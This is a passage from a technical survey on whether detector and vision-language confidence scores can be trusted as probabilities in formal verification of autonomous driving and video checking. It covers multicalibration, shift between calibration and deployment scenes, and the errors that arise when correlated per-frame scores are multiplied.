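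Other road users can make the problem circular. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a vehicle that keeps a safety distance calculated from how pedestrians behave. A new distance changes how the vehicle drives, and pedestrians then react differently, which makes the calculation out of date. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin that stops changing when this cycle repeats. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats a threshold as valid only for the controller that produced its data, and adds an allowance for the shift in data before using the threshold with the next controller.

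### Calibration within many groups

One response is to require calibration within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, where their concern was fairness. For example, a bank could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. The predictions would be calibrated but would hurt the people who were likely to repay.

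To achieve multicalibration, an engineer chooses groups, which may overlap. An algorithm then looks for a group in which the average score differs from the observed frequency, shifts the scores in that group, and repeats. Every shift lowers the squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process ends. In the crossing example, the algorithm would raise the daylight scores from 0.9 to 0.99 and lower the dusk scores to 0.81.

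The guarantee covers only groups that are large enough to measure and that the algorithm can recognise from its input. "Images at dusk" may qualify, but "images in which a van hides a pedestrian completely" does not, because nothing in the image shows that the pedestrian is there. Measuring a frequency of about 0.9 to within 0.02, with 95 per cent confidence, takes around 860 labelled images from the group. If one image in 1,000 has a score of 0.9 and shows a wet road at dusk, the engineer needs to collect about 860,000 images. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that calibration on every possible subgroup is unattainable from a small sample, since it would essentially require perfect predictions.

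Two detectors can both pass the test on all the chosen groups and still disagree about many images. Roth and Tolbert use this disagreement to find and correct errors. Among the images that the first detector scores clearly higher than the second does, the observed frequency cannot match both average scores, so at least one detector is wrong there and the engineer can correct it. Repeating this for models with a squared error of at most 0.1 takes roughly 34,000 labelled examples. With 95 per cent confidence, the corrected models then agree to within 0.05 on 95 per cent of cases. The procedure gives no certainty about any single image, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the reference class problem remains for individual predictions.

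### Conditioning on the state of the model

A verification engineer can also choose groups that match the states of the model. If the Markov chain has separate states for daylight and dusk, each with its own frequency, the model checker computes 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.65, the correct average over trips. Watson and colleagues take this approach, using separate tables for bright and dark taxiways.

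*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to limits on the size of perception errors. These errors often depend on the system's state; a camera image, for example, may blur at high speed. The method divides the possible states into regions, sets a separate error limit for each, and uses a search algorithm to choose regions that keep the limits tight. In tests on a simulated car climbing a hill and on a small racing car, the range of positions that each car might reach was much smaller than with limits that varied only over time.

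Each added condition gives the model more states and leaves fewer labelled images per state. Even within a state, the controller can affect which images the car encounters. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) warns that this can make prediction errors in a region differ between calibration and use. It widens the error limit according to the region's size, assuming that errors change only gradually from one input to the next.

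### Why more data cannot settle the probability for one image

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that without assumptions about the data, no amount of it is enough to estimate the posterior for each image with a guaranteed margin of error. An engineer who makes no such assumptions therefore cannot avoid choosing groups by collecting more data.

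If no image ever occurs twice, two different worlds can produce labelled data that look the same. In one, every image has a true posterior of 0.9 for "pedestrian". In the other, every image has a definite answer, which is "pedestrian" for 90 per cent of images and "no pedestrian" for the rest, with no pattern. An interval that is reliable in both worlds must usually contain the actual answer, 0 or 1, as well as 0.9.

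Such intervals must be wide. If the true posterior is always 0.9, Barber's formula gives an average length of at least 0.5 at 90 per cent confidence and at least 0.75 at 95 per cent. These lower bounds do not depend on the amount of data.

Assumptions can make the intervals narrower. For example, an engineer who assumes that similar images have similar posteriors can learn about one image from its neighbours. But a dark coat at dusk may change only a few pixels and make a pedestrian much harder to see, so the engineer has to justify the measure of similarity. Estimating a group frequency does not require such a measure, because the engineer can keep collecting labelled images from the group.

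### Probability as a degree of belief

A Bayesian can reply that a probability does not have to be a frequency. On this view, a weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 40 per cent is stating the odds at which they would bet on it. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequency as irrelevant to judging the probability of any single event. A score of 0.9 could then express a degree of belief about one image, without reference to any group.

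A degree of belief must belong to someone, so the engineer must decide whether to adopt the softmax output as their own. On Dawid's account of personal probability, a group frequency is a suitable guide only if the engineer regards the cases as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. An engineer who knows only that a calibrated detector gave a score of 0.9 has good reason to believe "pedestrian" to degree 0.9. Once the engineer learns that the image was taken at dusk, the appropriate degree is 0.81. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that calling probabilities beliefs leaves the main problem unsolved, because people still need to know which facts should constrain those beliefs.

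Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another expects to be calibrated, but such a forecaster can still be wrong. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) add in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that the forecaster always expects this if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but otherwise only under further conditions. A detector on the road normally gets no such feedback.

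The Bayesian view also does not justify multiplying the scores. Suppose an engineer knows that the detector is more accurate in daylight than at dusk, but not when a trip took place. Learning that the first report was right makes daylight more likely, which raises the engineer's belief in the second report from 0.90 to 0.91. The engineer's degree of belief that all five reports are right should be 0.65, the same as the average over trips.

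If a model's inputs are degrees of belief, so is its satisfaction probability. It is how strongly the engineer should believe that a run satisfies the formula, given the scores and the model's assumptions. This reading suits a video automaton, which describes a single recording. But "the car fails to brake on one approach in 8,000" is a claim about frequency. To support it, the engineer needs error rates from the conditions the car will meet under its own controller.

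## What happens to calibration when the scenes change?

An engineer may calibrate a detector in one city in summer and then use it in another city in winter. The new images can differ from the calibration set in several ways, and each difference can change how often detections with a score of 0.9 are correct.

| Kind of shift | Example at the crossing | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| changed appearance | fog, a new camera, another city's streets | the scores that the same kinds of scene receive |
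| changed base rates | fewer people on foot | the share of images that show a pedestrian |
| unknown objects | a deer on the crossing | some images have no correct class |

Real changes usually combine these. A move from Boston to Singapore alters the streets, the traffic and the types of vehicle at once.

### Why a recalibration map does not carry over

Let d(s) be the share of images with a pedestrian that receive a score of s, a(s) the share of images without one that receive it, and π the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of images scored s that show a pedestrian is

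R(s) = π·d(s) / (π·d(s) + (1 − π)·a(s))

A recalibration map is an estimate of R(s) from the calibration set. Suppose the engineer collects this set in clear weather and half of its images show a pedestrian. A score of about 0.6 occurs in 10 per cent of the images with a pedestrian and 1 per cent of those without, so the map turns 0.6 into 0.91. In fog the detector mistakes more signs and bollards for people, and this score occurs in 5 per cent of the images without a pedestrian. Only 67 per cent of the foggy images with this score show a pedestrian, but the map still gives 0.91.

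An engineer who knows the new base rate can correct for it. Fog is harder to correct for because it changes d(s) and a(s), and the new values can't be bounded using photographs taken in clear weather. A deer that the detector mistakes for a person also adds to a(s), by an amount that can't be estimated from the calibration images.

The logistic map for Grounded-SAM is steep, so small changes in score produce large changes in probability. A scene that scores 0.56, the map's midpoint, has a probability of 0.50. If a different camera raises the score by 0.05, the probability becomes 0.92, and if it lowers the score by 0.05, the probability becomes 0.08. A rise of 0.01 changes it to 0.62.

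### Image classifiers under corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison of calibration methods under shift. They damaged the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, simulating shift by randomly replacing some of its input values. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each test set, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

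| Data | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127; 0.288 | 0.049; 0.180 | 0.037; 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.102; 0.164 | 0.072; 0.129 | 0.032; 0.053 |
| ad clicks | 0.097; 0.135 | 0.113; 0.149 | 0.100; 0.141 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on undamaged data, lost much of its benefit as the damage grew. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median error by 61 per cent but the upper-quartile error by only 38 per cent. On the advertising data it made calibration slightly worse.

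Recalibration on familiar images can do more serious harm to other networks. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) tested seven ImageNet networks on corrupted images. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of five networks but raised it for the other two, in one case from 0.063 to 0.143. Isotonic regression raised it for six. This can happen when a network is underconfident on clean images. Recalibration raises its scores, which are then too high when corruption lowers its accuracy.

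### Detectors in fog and in other cities

Results for object detectors are less uniform. In *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift*, Munir, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained two detectors on street scenes from Cityscapes and tested them on similar scenes, on similar scenes with simulated dense fog, and on BDD100K, a separate collection of driving images. The table gives the detection ECE (D-ECE).

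| Detector | Cityscapes | Simulated fog | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 0.151 | 0.184 | 0.195 |
| FCOS with temperature scaling | 0.253 | 0.227 | 0.274 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.162 | 0.084 | 0.163 |
| Faster R-CNN with temperature scaling | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling made FCOS worse even on Cityscapes, so shift cannot be the whole explanation. The way the researchers fitted the temperature may also have contributed. Kuzucu and colleagues found this weakness in several similar comparisons.

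Faster R-CNN's calibration error halved in fog, although its average precision fell from 38.3 to 22.7. This can happen if the detector was underconfident in clear weather. For example, if 65 per cent of its boxes with a score of 0.5 are correct in clear weather and 52 per cent are correct in fog, the gap between score and precision shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02 because the detector got worse. Since D-ECE ignores missed pedestrians, fog could improve the calibration of the reported boxes in the braking example while raising the probability of failure.

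In some tests, recalibration still worked well on new scenes. Oksuz and colleagues fitted a linear correction for each class on COCO and tested it on 45,000 images from Objects365, a different collection with the same kinds of objects. For Faster R-CNN, the localisation-aware error (LaECE) fell from 0.433 to 0.177. In a similar test with driving images, they fitted the correction on nuImages and applied it to BDD100K, and the error fell from 0.265 to 0.098.

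The researchers then corrupted the test images. LaECE rose only from 0.173 to 0.181 for Faster R-CNN on everyday scenes and fell from 0.095 to 0.072 on driving scenes. Detection became much less accurate in both. The detectors could reject the most heavily corrupted images, which probably made the results look somewhat better.

A correction fitted on other data seems to help most when the original scores are very poorly calibrated. Faster R-CNN was badly overconfident, so even a rough correction removed most of its calibration error. Deformable DETR's error on everyday scenes only fell from 0.159 to 0.157.

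*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of driving, reports similar results. It tests two detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around objects, one using cameras and the other using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The researchers fitted isotonic regression separately for each class on familiar scenes and then applied ten kinds of corruption at three strengths. The table gives D-ECE averaged over classes and score cut-offs.

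| Detector and test scenes | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| camera, familiar scenes | 0.086 | 0.030 |
| camera, corrupted scenes | 0.130 | 0.074 |
| lidar, familiar scenes | 0.155 | 0.019 |
| lidar, corrupted scenes | 0.225 | 0.071 |
| camera, from Boston to Singapore | 0.101 | 0.051 |

Recalibration lowered the error in every row, but under corruption the camera detector's error was still two and a half times as high as on familiar scenes, and the lidar detector's was almost four times as high. A simpler correction, one temperature for all classes, lowered the camera detector's error under corruption only from 0.130 to 0.123.

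Lowering every score as a precaution does not solve the problem, because it would make underconfident scores less accurate. *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a 2026 survey of detection in new settings, notes that shift can make a detector overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with the class, the size of the object and the region of the image.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models have the same problem whenever their calibration data differ from the images they are asked about. NeuS-V, for example, sets its threshold using captioned photographs but applies it to generated video. Du and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence barely changes when an image is degraded. A model that behaves this way becomes more overconfident as its accuracy falls.

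*MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical vision-language models, directly tests whether calibration carries over from ordinary datasets to shifted ones. It covers seven calibration methods and uses retinal photographs, chest X-rays and tissue images. With several models and three repetitions of each combination, there are 630 runs. A developer of a video tool could use the same design, calibrating on labelled photographs and testing on labelled dashcam footage.

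Zollo and Zemel say the standard remedy for robots is to collect a small labelled set from the robot's own task and fit the correction to it. They ran their experiments with vision-language-action models in simulation, and they say much more work is needed to establish whether the findings apply to real settings.

### Why a network can be certain about something unfamiliar

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network can become more confident as images move away from its training data. These networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For almost any input x, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the softmax score of some class as close to 1 as one likes.

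The proof relies on the shape of the function that such a network computes. Its units divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. As α grows, the point αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the logit of class k is

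f_k(αx) = α·⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the slope of the logit along the line. The class with the steepest slope pulls further and further ahead, so its softmax score approaches 1.

For example, if two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the gap between their logits is 0.2α, so the higher score is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, but the network then reaches the same scores at twice the value of α, so temperature scaling cannot remove the effect.

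The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement, and that the input can grow without limit. Camera images do not meet the second condition because their pixel values have a maximum. The theorem also does not cover transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear. For a sigmoid score, the same argument gives a limit of 0 or 1 whenever the slope is not zero. A detector's confidence that a pedestrian is on the crossing could therefore approach 0 as easily as 1.

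The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, but Hein and colleagues observed similar behaviour in experiments. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images. Its average confidence was still 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed random noise, though neither set contained any of its classes. When the researchers scaled up the pixel values of noise images and clipped them to the valid range, the network's confidence was above 0.95 on 99.9 per cent of these images.

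This behaviour depends on the architecture. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, give all classes nearly equal scores on inputs far from those examples.

### What the remedies require

Several methods aim to keep scores reliable under shift. Each one replaces labelled images from the new scenes with some other knowledge or assumption.

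| Method | What the engineer must know or assume about the new scenes |
|---|---|
| ensemble | where the networks are wrong, they will disagree |
| recalibration on corrupted images | the kinds and strengths of change to expect |
| density-aware recalibration | unusual features signal errors there as they do in familiar scenes |
| importance weighting | how common each kind of image is, and that the calibration set contains every kind |
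| rejecting unfamiliar images | unfamiliar images will look unfamiliar to the system, and it has a safe alternative |

An ensemble averages the scores of several networks trained from different random starting values. If the networks disagree about an unusual image, the average is less extreme than the most extreme individual score. In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles were the best calibrated of the three options on corrupted photographs, and five networks gave most of the gain. On the advertising data, however, their ECE was no lower than a single network's. Networks trained on the same images can also miss the same things, such as a dark coat in fog, and averaging cannot correct an error that they all make.

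Combining detectors is harder than combining classifiers because the system must first decide which boxes refer to the same object. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that an ensemble of six camera detectors often merged neighbouring boxes. On familiar scenes, the ensemble was less accurate than a single detector and had a higher D-ECE (0.091 compared with 0.086). They did not test ensembles under shift, so the good results for classifiers may not hold for detectors on crowded streets.

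Tomani and colleagues fit the usual recalibration methods to calibration images with added random noise. They use ten noise strengths, chosen so that accuracy falls in equal steps from its normal level to chance. For the seven ImageNet networks, isotonic regression fitted this way gave an average ECE under corruption of between 0.029 and 0.101, compared with 0.122 to 0.181 when fitted on clean images. Calibration on clean images did not get worse.

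Temperature scaling gave mixed results. Fitting it on noisy images left the error on clean images about as high as with no recalibration. For one network, VGG19, it also raised the average error on corrupted images from 0.045 to 0.093. The method applies the same temperature to clean images, where high scores may be justified, and to badly corrupted ones, where they are not.

Tomani and colleagues argue that random noise is a reasonable general substitute because nobody knows in advance how the images will drift. Some of their test corruptions are types of noise, which favours the method, but the method also improved calibration on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects from new angles and against new backgrounds. *Meta-Calibration*, a 2021 paper that adjusts training with corrupted images, warns that its success probably depends on whether the training shifts are as strong as those met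 later.

Methods that change a detector's training face similar limits. In one comparison, *Cal-DETR* lowered D-ECE by 0.041 on familiar images but by only 0.010 on new ones. *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection* (2024) reports that training on more varied images made a detector more accurate in new settings but worsened its calibration in both old and new ones, until the researchers added a further training step.

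Density-aware recalibration, a method by Beemelmanns and colleagues, adapts the correction to each detection. It models the internal features of correct detections in the training data, measures how typical a new detection's features are, and adjusts the score to match. It needs no images from the new scenes. When the researchers calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, D-ECE fell from 0.051 with ordinary isotonic regression to 0.036. On corrupted images the improvement was much smaller, from 0.074 to 0.072. The method learns only from familiar scenes how unusual features relate to errors, and this relationship may be different in fog.

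**Importance weighting.** This method gives more weight to calibration images of kinds that are more common in the new scenes. If p(x) is the probability of image x in the calibration data and q(x) is its probability in the new scenes, the weight is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Suppose that a detector gives 1,000 calibration images a score of 0.9. It is right on 99 per cent of the 900 taken in daylight and 81 per cent of the 100 taken at dusk, so the unweighted frequency is 97 per cent. If the two conditions are equally common among images scored 0.9 in the new scenes, each daylight image gets a weight of 0.56 and each dusk image a weight of 5, and the weighted frequency is 90 per cent. The weighted estimate is less precise. Under a common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to only about 360 unweighted ones.

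The engineer can estimate the weights from unlabelled images of the new scenes. But the method assumes that an image of a given kind is as likely to show a pedestrian in the new scenes as in the old ones, and that the calibration set contains every kind of image that will occur. If it contains no foggy images, p(x) is zero for them, and reweighting the other images can't make up for their absence. Even when the calibration images and the new images overlap in principle, images from two cities may be so easy to tell apart that a few calibration images receive nearly all the weight.

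A system can also refuse to use scores from images that seem unfamiliar. Oksuz and colleagues measured an image's uncertainty by averaging 1 minus the score over its three most confident detections. For detectors trained on everyday scenes, a random unfamiliar image had a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one more than 99 per cent of the time when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, but only 84 to 86 per cent of the time when they were everyday photographs of other objects.

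These unfamiliar images contained none of the objects the detectors had learned. A street with a deer on it usually has cars too, and three confidently detected cars would make the image seem familiar. Noisy images can also escape rejection. In the planner by Schäfers and colleagues, the classifier was often confidently wrong about noisy traffic lights.

Hein and colleagues tried to reduce this overconfidence by rewarding low confidence on noise and slightly altered noise during training. The average confidence of their CIFAR-10 network on noise dropped from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images, it stayed at 0.76.

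### What a verifier can claim when the new scenes are unknown

If an engineer has no labelled images from the new scenes and no evidence that one of these assumptions holds there, they cannot give a single satisfaction probability for those scenes, but they can still make weaker claims.

The engineer can state the result conditionally. In the braking example, the probability of failure is at most 0.001 if the three looks are independent and each misses the pedestrian with a probability of at most 0.10. This is a fact about the model, so it remains true in any weather. The engineer can later test whether the detector meets both conditions in fog.

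If the engineer knows how often unfamiliar scenes occur, they can bound the overall failure probability by assuming that the car fails in every one. Suppose that unfamiliar scenes make up at most 1 per cent of approaches with a pedestrian and that the original failure probability of 0.000125 holds for the rest. The overall failure probability is then at most 0.99 × 0.000125 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0101. This limit is about 80 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the unfamiliar scenes, so better calibration on familiar images would hardly change it.

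A monitor that recognises unfamiliar scenes and safely stops the car could lower the limit. If it recognises 90 per cent of them, the limit falls to about 0.0011. But the engineer has to measure that rate on some set of unfamiliar images, and a monitor that easily recognises images of house numbers as unfamiliar may still miss fog.

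## What happens when scores are multiplied over many frames and propositions?

Requirements in temporal logic usually cover many frames. To find the probability that a pedestrian stays on the crossing throughout a clip, a video automaton multiplies one score per frame, so the result includes the error from every frame. The multiplication is also valid only if the frames are independent, which is rarely true of frames showing the same street.

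### How a small error grows

If a proposition is true with probability p in each of n independent frames, it is true in all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Probability per frame | 10 frames | 50 frames | 300 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.002 |

Lowering the probability per frame from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the product over 50 frames from 0.61 to 0.36. That difference of 0.01 per frame is about the average error that remained after Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated Deformable DETR.

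The three columns could all describe the same ten-second clip, sampled at one, five or 30 frames per second. The sampling rate doesn't affect whether the pedestrian stayed on the crossing, but with a score of 0.99 per frame, raising the rate from one to 30 frames per second lowers the computed probability from 0.90 to 0.05.

With "eventually", the probability grows with the number of frames instead of shrinking. Suppose the crossing is empty and the detector gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.02 in each of 50 frames. The computed probability that a pedestrian appears at some point is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64. Extra propositions have the same effect as extra frames. If a formula requires five propositions to hold in all 50 frames, the result is a product of 250 scores, which is 0.08 if each score is 0.99.

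### Limits that hold without independence

An engineer who knows only the individual probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ can still limit the probability that all n propositions are true:

max(0, p₁ + ... + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, ..., pₙ)

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. The upper limit holds because the propositions cannot all be true more often than the least likely one is. The lower limit holds because the probability that at least one proposition is false is no more than the sum of the probabilities that each is false, a result known as the union bound.

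If a proposition has probability 0.99 in each of 50 frames, the probability that it holds in all of them is between 0.50 and 0.99 when nothing is assumed about dependence between frames. At 0.98 per frame, the range is 0 to 0.98, so the individual probabilities barely constrain the probability for the whole clip.

In the braking example, each of the three looks misses with probability 0.05. Without assuming independence, the probability that all three miss can be anything from 0 to 0.05. It reaches 0.05 if the misses always happen together, for example because the detector never recognises a certain dark coat. The second and third looks then don't help, and the car fails to brake on one approach in 20, instead of the one in 8,000 expected under independence.

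### Why the product rule errs in both directions

Suppose two looks each go wrong with probability e, and their errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the errors always occur together. Then

P(both wrong) = e² + r·e(1 − e)

P(both right) = (1 − e)² + r·e(1 − e)

A positive correlation between errors adds the same amount to the probability that the detector is always right and the probability that it is always wrong, so the product rule underestimates both. It therefore underestimates the reliability of a system that needs the detector to be right every time, and overestimates the reliability of a redundant system, which fails only if the detector is wrong every time.

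Correlation between errors has a much larger effect on redundancy. With an error rate of 0.05, increasing the correlation from 0 to 0.6 raises the probability that both looks are right from 0.90 to 0.93. The probability that both are wrong rises from 0.0025 to 0.031, about twelve times as high.

A correlation of 0.6 between errors is realistic even for separate networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting weights. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. Changing the training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional object helped more, though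 not enough to make their errors independent.

Much of the appeal of redundancy depends on the assumption that subsystems are independent. In one scenario for proving that a car is safer than a human driver, two independent subsystems would need about 28,700 times less test data than a single system.

Consecutive frames of a video have even more in common. As a rule of thumb, Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames are probably highly correlated if the car has moved less than one metre between them, and only weakly correlated after ten metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 14 metres per second. By this rule, one second of video contains between one and 14 separate observations, however many frames the camera records. Fog can extend for kilometres, so even observations made far apart may share an error.

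### A guarantee that multiplies accuracies

*Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, by Yunhao Yang, Cyrus Neary and Ufuk Topcu, derives a safety guarantee from such a product. In its main example, a controller built from GPT-4's instructions crosses a road at a traffic light, using Grounded-SAM to detect a green light. The controller treats "the light is green" as true if the score is above 0.45, false if it is below 0.2, and uncertain in between, in which case it waits. In one image, Grounded-SAM misclassified a red light as green with a score of 0.4, so the controller waited.

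The scores only sort the answers into these three groups, and the probabilities come from counting correct answers. On driving scenes from the Argoverse dataset, 98.3 per cent of the "true" answers and 97.5 per cent of the "false" answers were right. A non-probabilistic model checker then confirms that the controller never crosses without a green light as long as every definite answer is right. The paper concludes that a run with at most N definite answers is safe with a probability of at least 0.975^N.

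This step requires the errors to be independent, or at least each answer to be 97.5 per cent reliable whatever happened before. The theorem does not list such a condition. The union bound gives a guarantee of 1 − 0.025N without either assumption.

| Definite answers, N | Product, 0.975^N | Union bound, 1 − 0.025N |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
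| 40 | 0.36 | 0 |

For the five definite answers in the road-crossing example, the union bound gives a guarantee only 0.006 lower than the one that assumes independence, so the engineer has little reason to assume independence. If the errors never coincide, the probability of a run without errors equals the union bound, so 0.975^N can overstate the controller's safety. If the errors are positively correlated, as is more likely, both formulas usually understate it.

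Over long runs, both the product and the union bound give weak guarantees. A controller that gets one definite answer per second gets 40 during a 40-second red light. The product then guarantees safety with a probability of only 0.36, and the union bound gives no guarantee.

Both formulas are also valid only if the 97.5 per cent accuracy holds for the images the controller receives. Yang, Neary and Topcu state the assumption that the validation and task images come from the same distribution. Their second example, a robot arm that removes red blocks from a table, fits this assumption poorly, because they calculate its probability of success as 0.975³, or 0.93, using the accuracies from the driving scenes.

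The choice of validation images can matter a great deal. The video search tool's curve for Grounded-SAM, which was fitted on ImageNet, maps a score of 0.45 to a probability of 0.004. This is not directly comparable with the 98.3 per cent figure, because that figure covers all scores above 0.45 and most of them may be much higher. Still, an engineer using the ImageNet curve would be unlikely to choose 0.45 as the threshold for "true".

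Even with matching images, these accuracies do not measure how often the detector reports green at a red light, which is the rate that matters for safety here.

### When a product of calibrated confidences stays calibrated

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) studies how combining several confidences affects calibration. A formal proof shows that a system is safe if certain assumptions hold, and a monitor for each assumption outputs a confidence that the assumption is true.

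For two monitors with outputs M₁ and M₂, let e₁ and e₂ be their largest calibration errors at any confidence level. The researchers prove that the ECE of the product M₁M₂ is at most

max( 4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂ )

where Var is the variance of a monitor's output. Among other conditions, the two assumptions must be independent of each other once the product is known.

The limit does not fall to zero even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated. If each output has a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.04. The guarantee for a single value is weaker. If the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the product is 0.5, the theory guarantees only that both assumptions hold with a probability of at least 0.25.

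Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The product of the two confidences had an ECE of 0.087 for the car and 0.109 for the underwater vehicle. A logistic regression that combined the confidences had lower ECEs of 0.049 and 0.070. The researchers had fitted the regression to cases where they knew whether the combined condition held, so the data already reflected any dependence between the assumptions.

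A developer of a video tool could similarly recalibrate the satisfaction probability on labelled videos, in addition to recalibrating the score for each frame. This recalibration would apply only to similar formulas and clips of similar length, because the error from multiplication changes with both.

### What happened to NeuS-V on newer videos

NeuS-V, the tool that grades generated videos, offers a practical test of multiplying scores. In *FVScore*, Do, Le and colleagues (2026) ran it on a new benchmark of 400 videos from the generators Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0. The prompts describe several connected events, with deadlines and exceptions, and people rated each video from 0 to 1.

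NeuS-V's scores clustered between 0 and 0.2. Their correlation with human ratings of how well the video matched its prompt was 0.263, but it fell to about 0.1 when the researchers doubled the number of frames. On EvalCrafter, an older benchmark with simpler prompts, it fell from 0.217 to about 0.1. Do and colleagues blame the way NeuS-V multiplies confidences across frames to evaluate the "always" operator, because a mistake in a single frame can sharply lower the whole product.

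Multiplying scores does not necessarily change the ranking of the videos. If doubling the frames repeated every score, it would square each product and leave the videos in the same order. But the squared values would cluster near zero, which can lower the kind of correlation measured here. New frames also bring new detector errors, which can change the order.

The researchers' own tool, FVScore, checks each proposition separately and replaces the strict temporal operators with soft ones.

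| Operator | What the soft version computes |
|---|---|
| always a | the average confidence in a over the frames |
| eventually a | the highest confidence in a in any frame |
| a until b | the lowest confidence in a before b occurs |

On the new benchmark, FVScore's correlation with human ratings of how well videos matched their prompts was 0.550 with the soft operators and 0.091 with strict ones. On VideoFeedback, which has simpler prompts, switching from soft to strict operators lowered the correlation from 0.558 to 0.368. These figures were calculated without a final step that drops violations people would barely notice.

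The soft operators do not remove every problem with long sequences. Using four times as many frames lowered FVScore's correlation on the new benchmark from 0.550 to 0.277. The researchers found that the extra frames included blurred ones in which detectors briefly missed objects. On VideoFeedback, however, the extra frames slightly improved the result.

The output of a soft operator is also no longer the probability that the formula is true. Suppose "pedestrian" has a confidence of 0.99 in 49 frames and 0.10 in one. The product is 0.06 and the average is 0.97. If the scores are calibrated, the average is the expected share of frames that show a pedestrian, whether or not the frames are independent. But "always" is false if the pedestrian is missing from even one frame. Do and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can give too little weight to a brief but catastrophic violation.

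Agreement with human ratings does not test calibration either, because the raters judged how faithful a video was and could give partial credit. If a video breaks a rule for one frame in 50, the correct satisfaction probability is 0, but a rater might reasonably give it 0.9. The strict operators' low correlation therefore does not prove that their probabilities were wrong. The effect of doubling the frames is better evidence against NeuS-V's scores, because sampling a clip more often does not change what happened in it.

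### Building dependence into the model

A Markov chain can represent dependent errors if its states record whatever the errors have in common. One approach is to add a hidden common condition, such as the weather. Suppose that 10 per cent of approaches take place in fog, where each look misses the pedestrian with probability 0.32, and that the miss rate in clear weather is 0.02. The average miss rate is still 0.05. The engineer makes one copy of the braking chain for each kind of weather and adds a starting state that leads to the copies with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The failure probability is then

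0.1 × 0.32³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ = 0.0033

This is 26 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from fog. The calculation follows the earlier one for trips in daylight and at dusk. If the engineer does not know how common fog is, they can model the weather as a choice in an MDP. The highest failure probability is then 0.32³, or 0.033.

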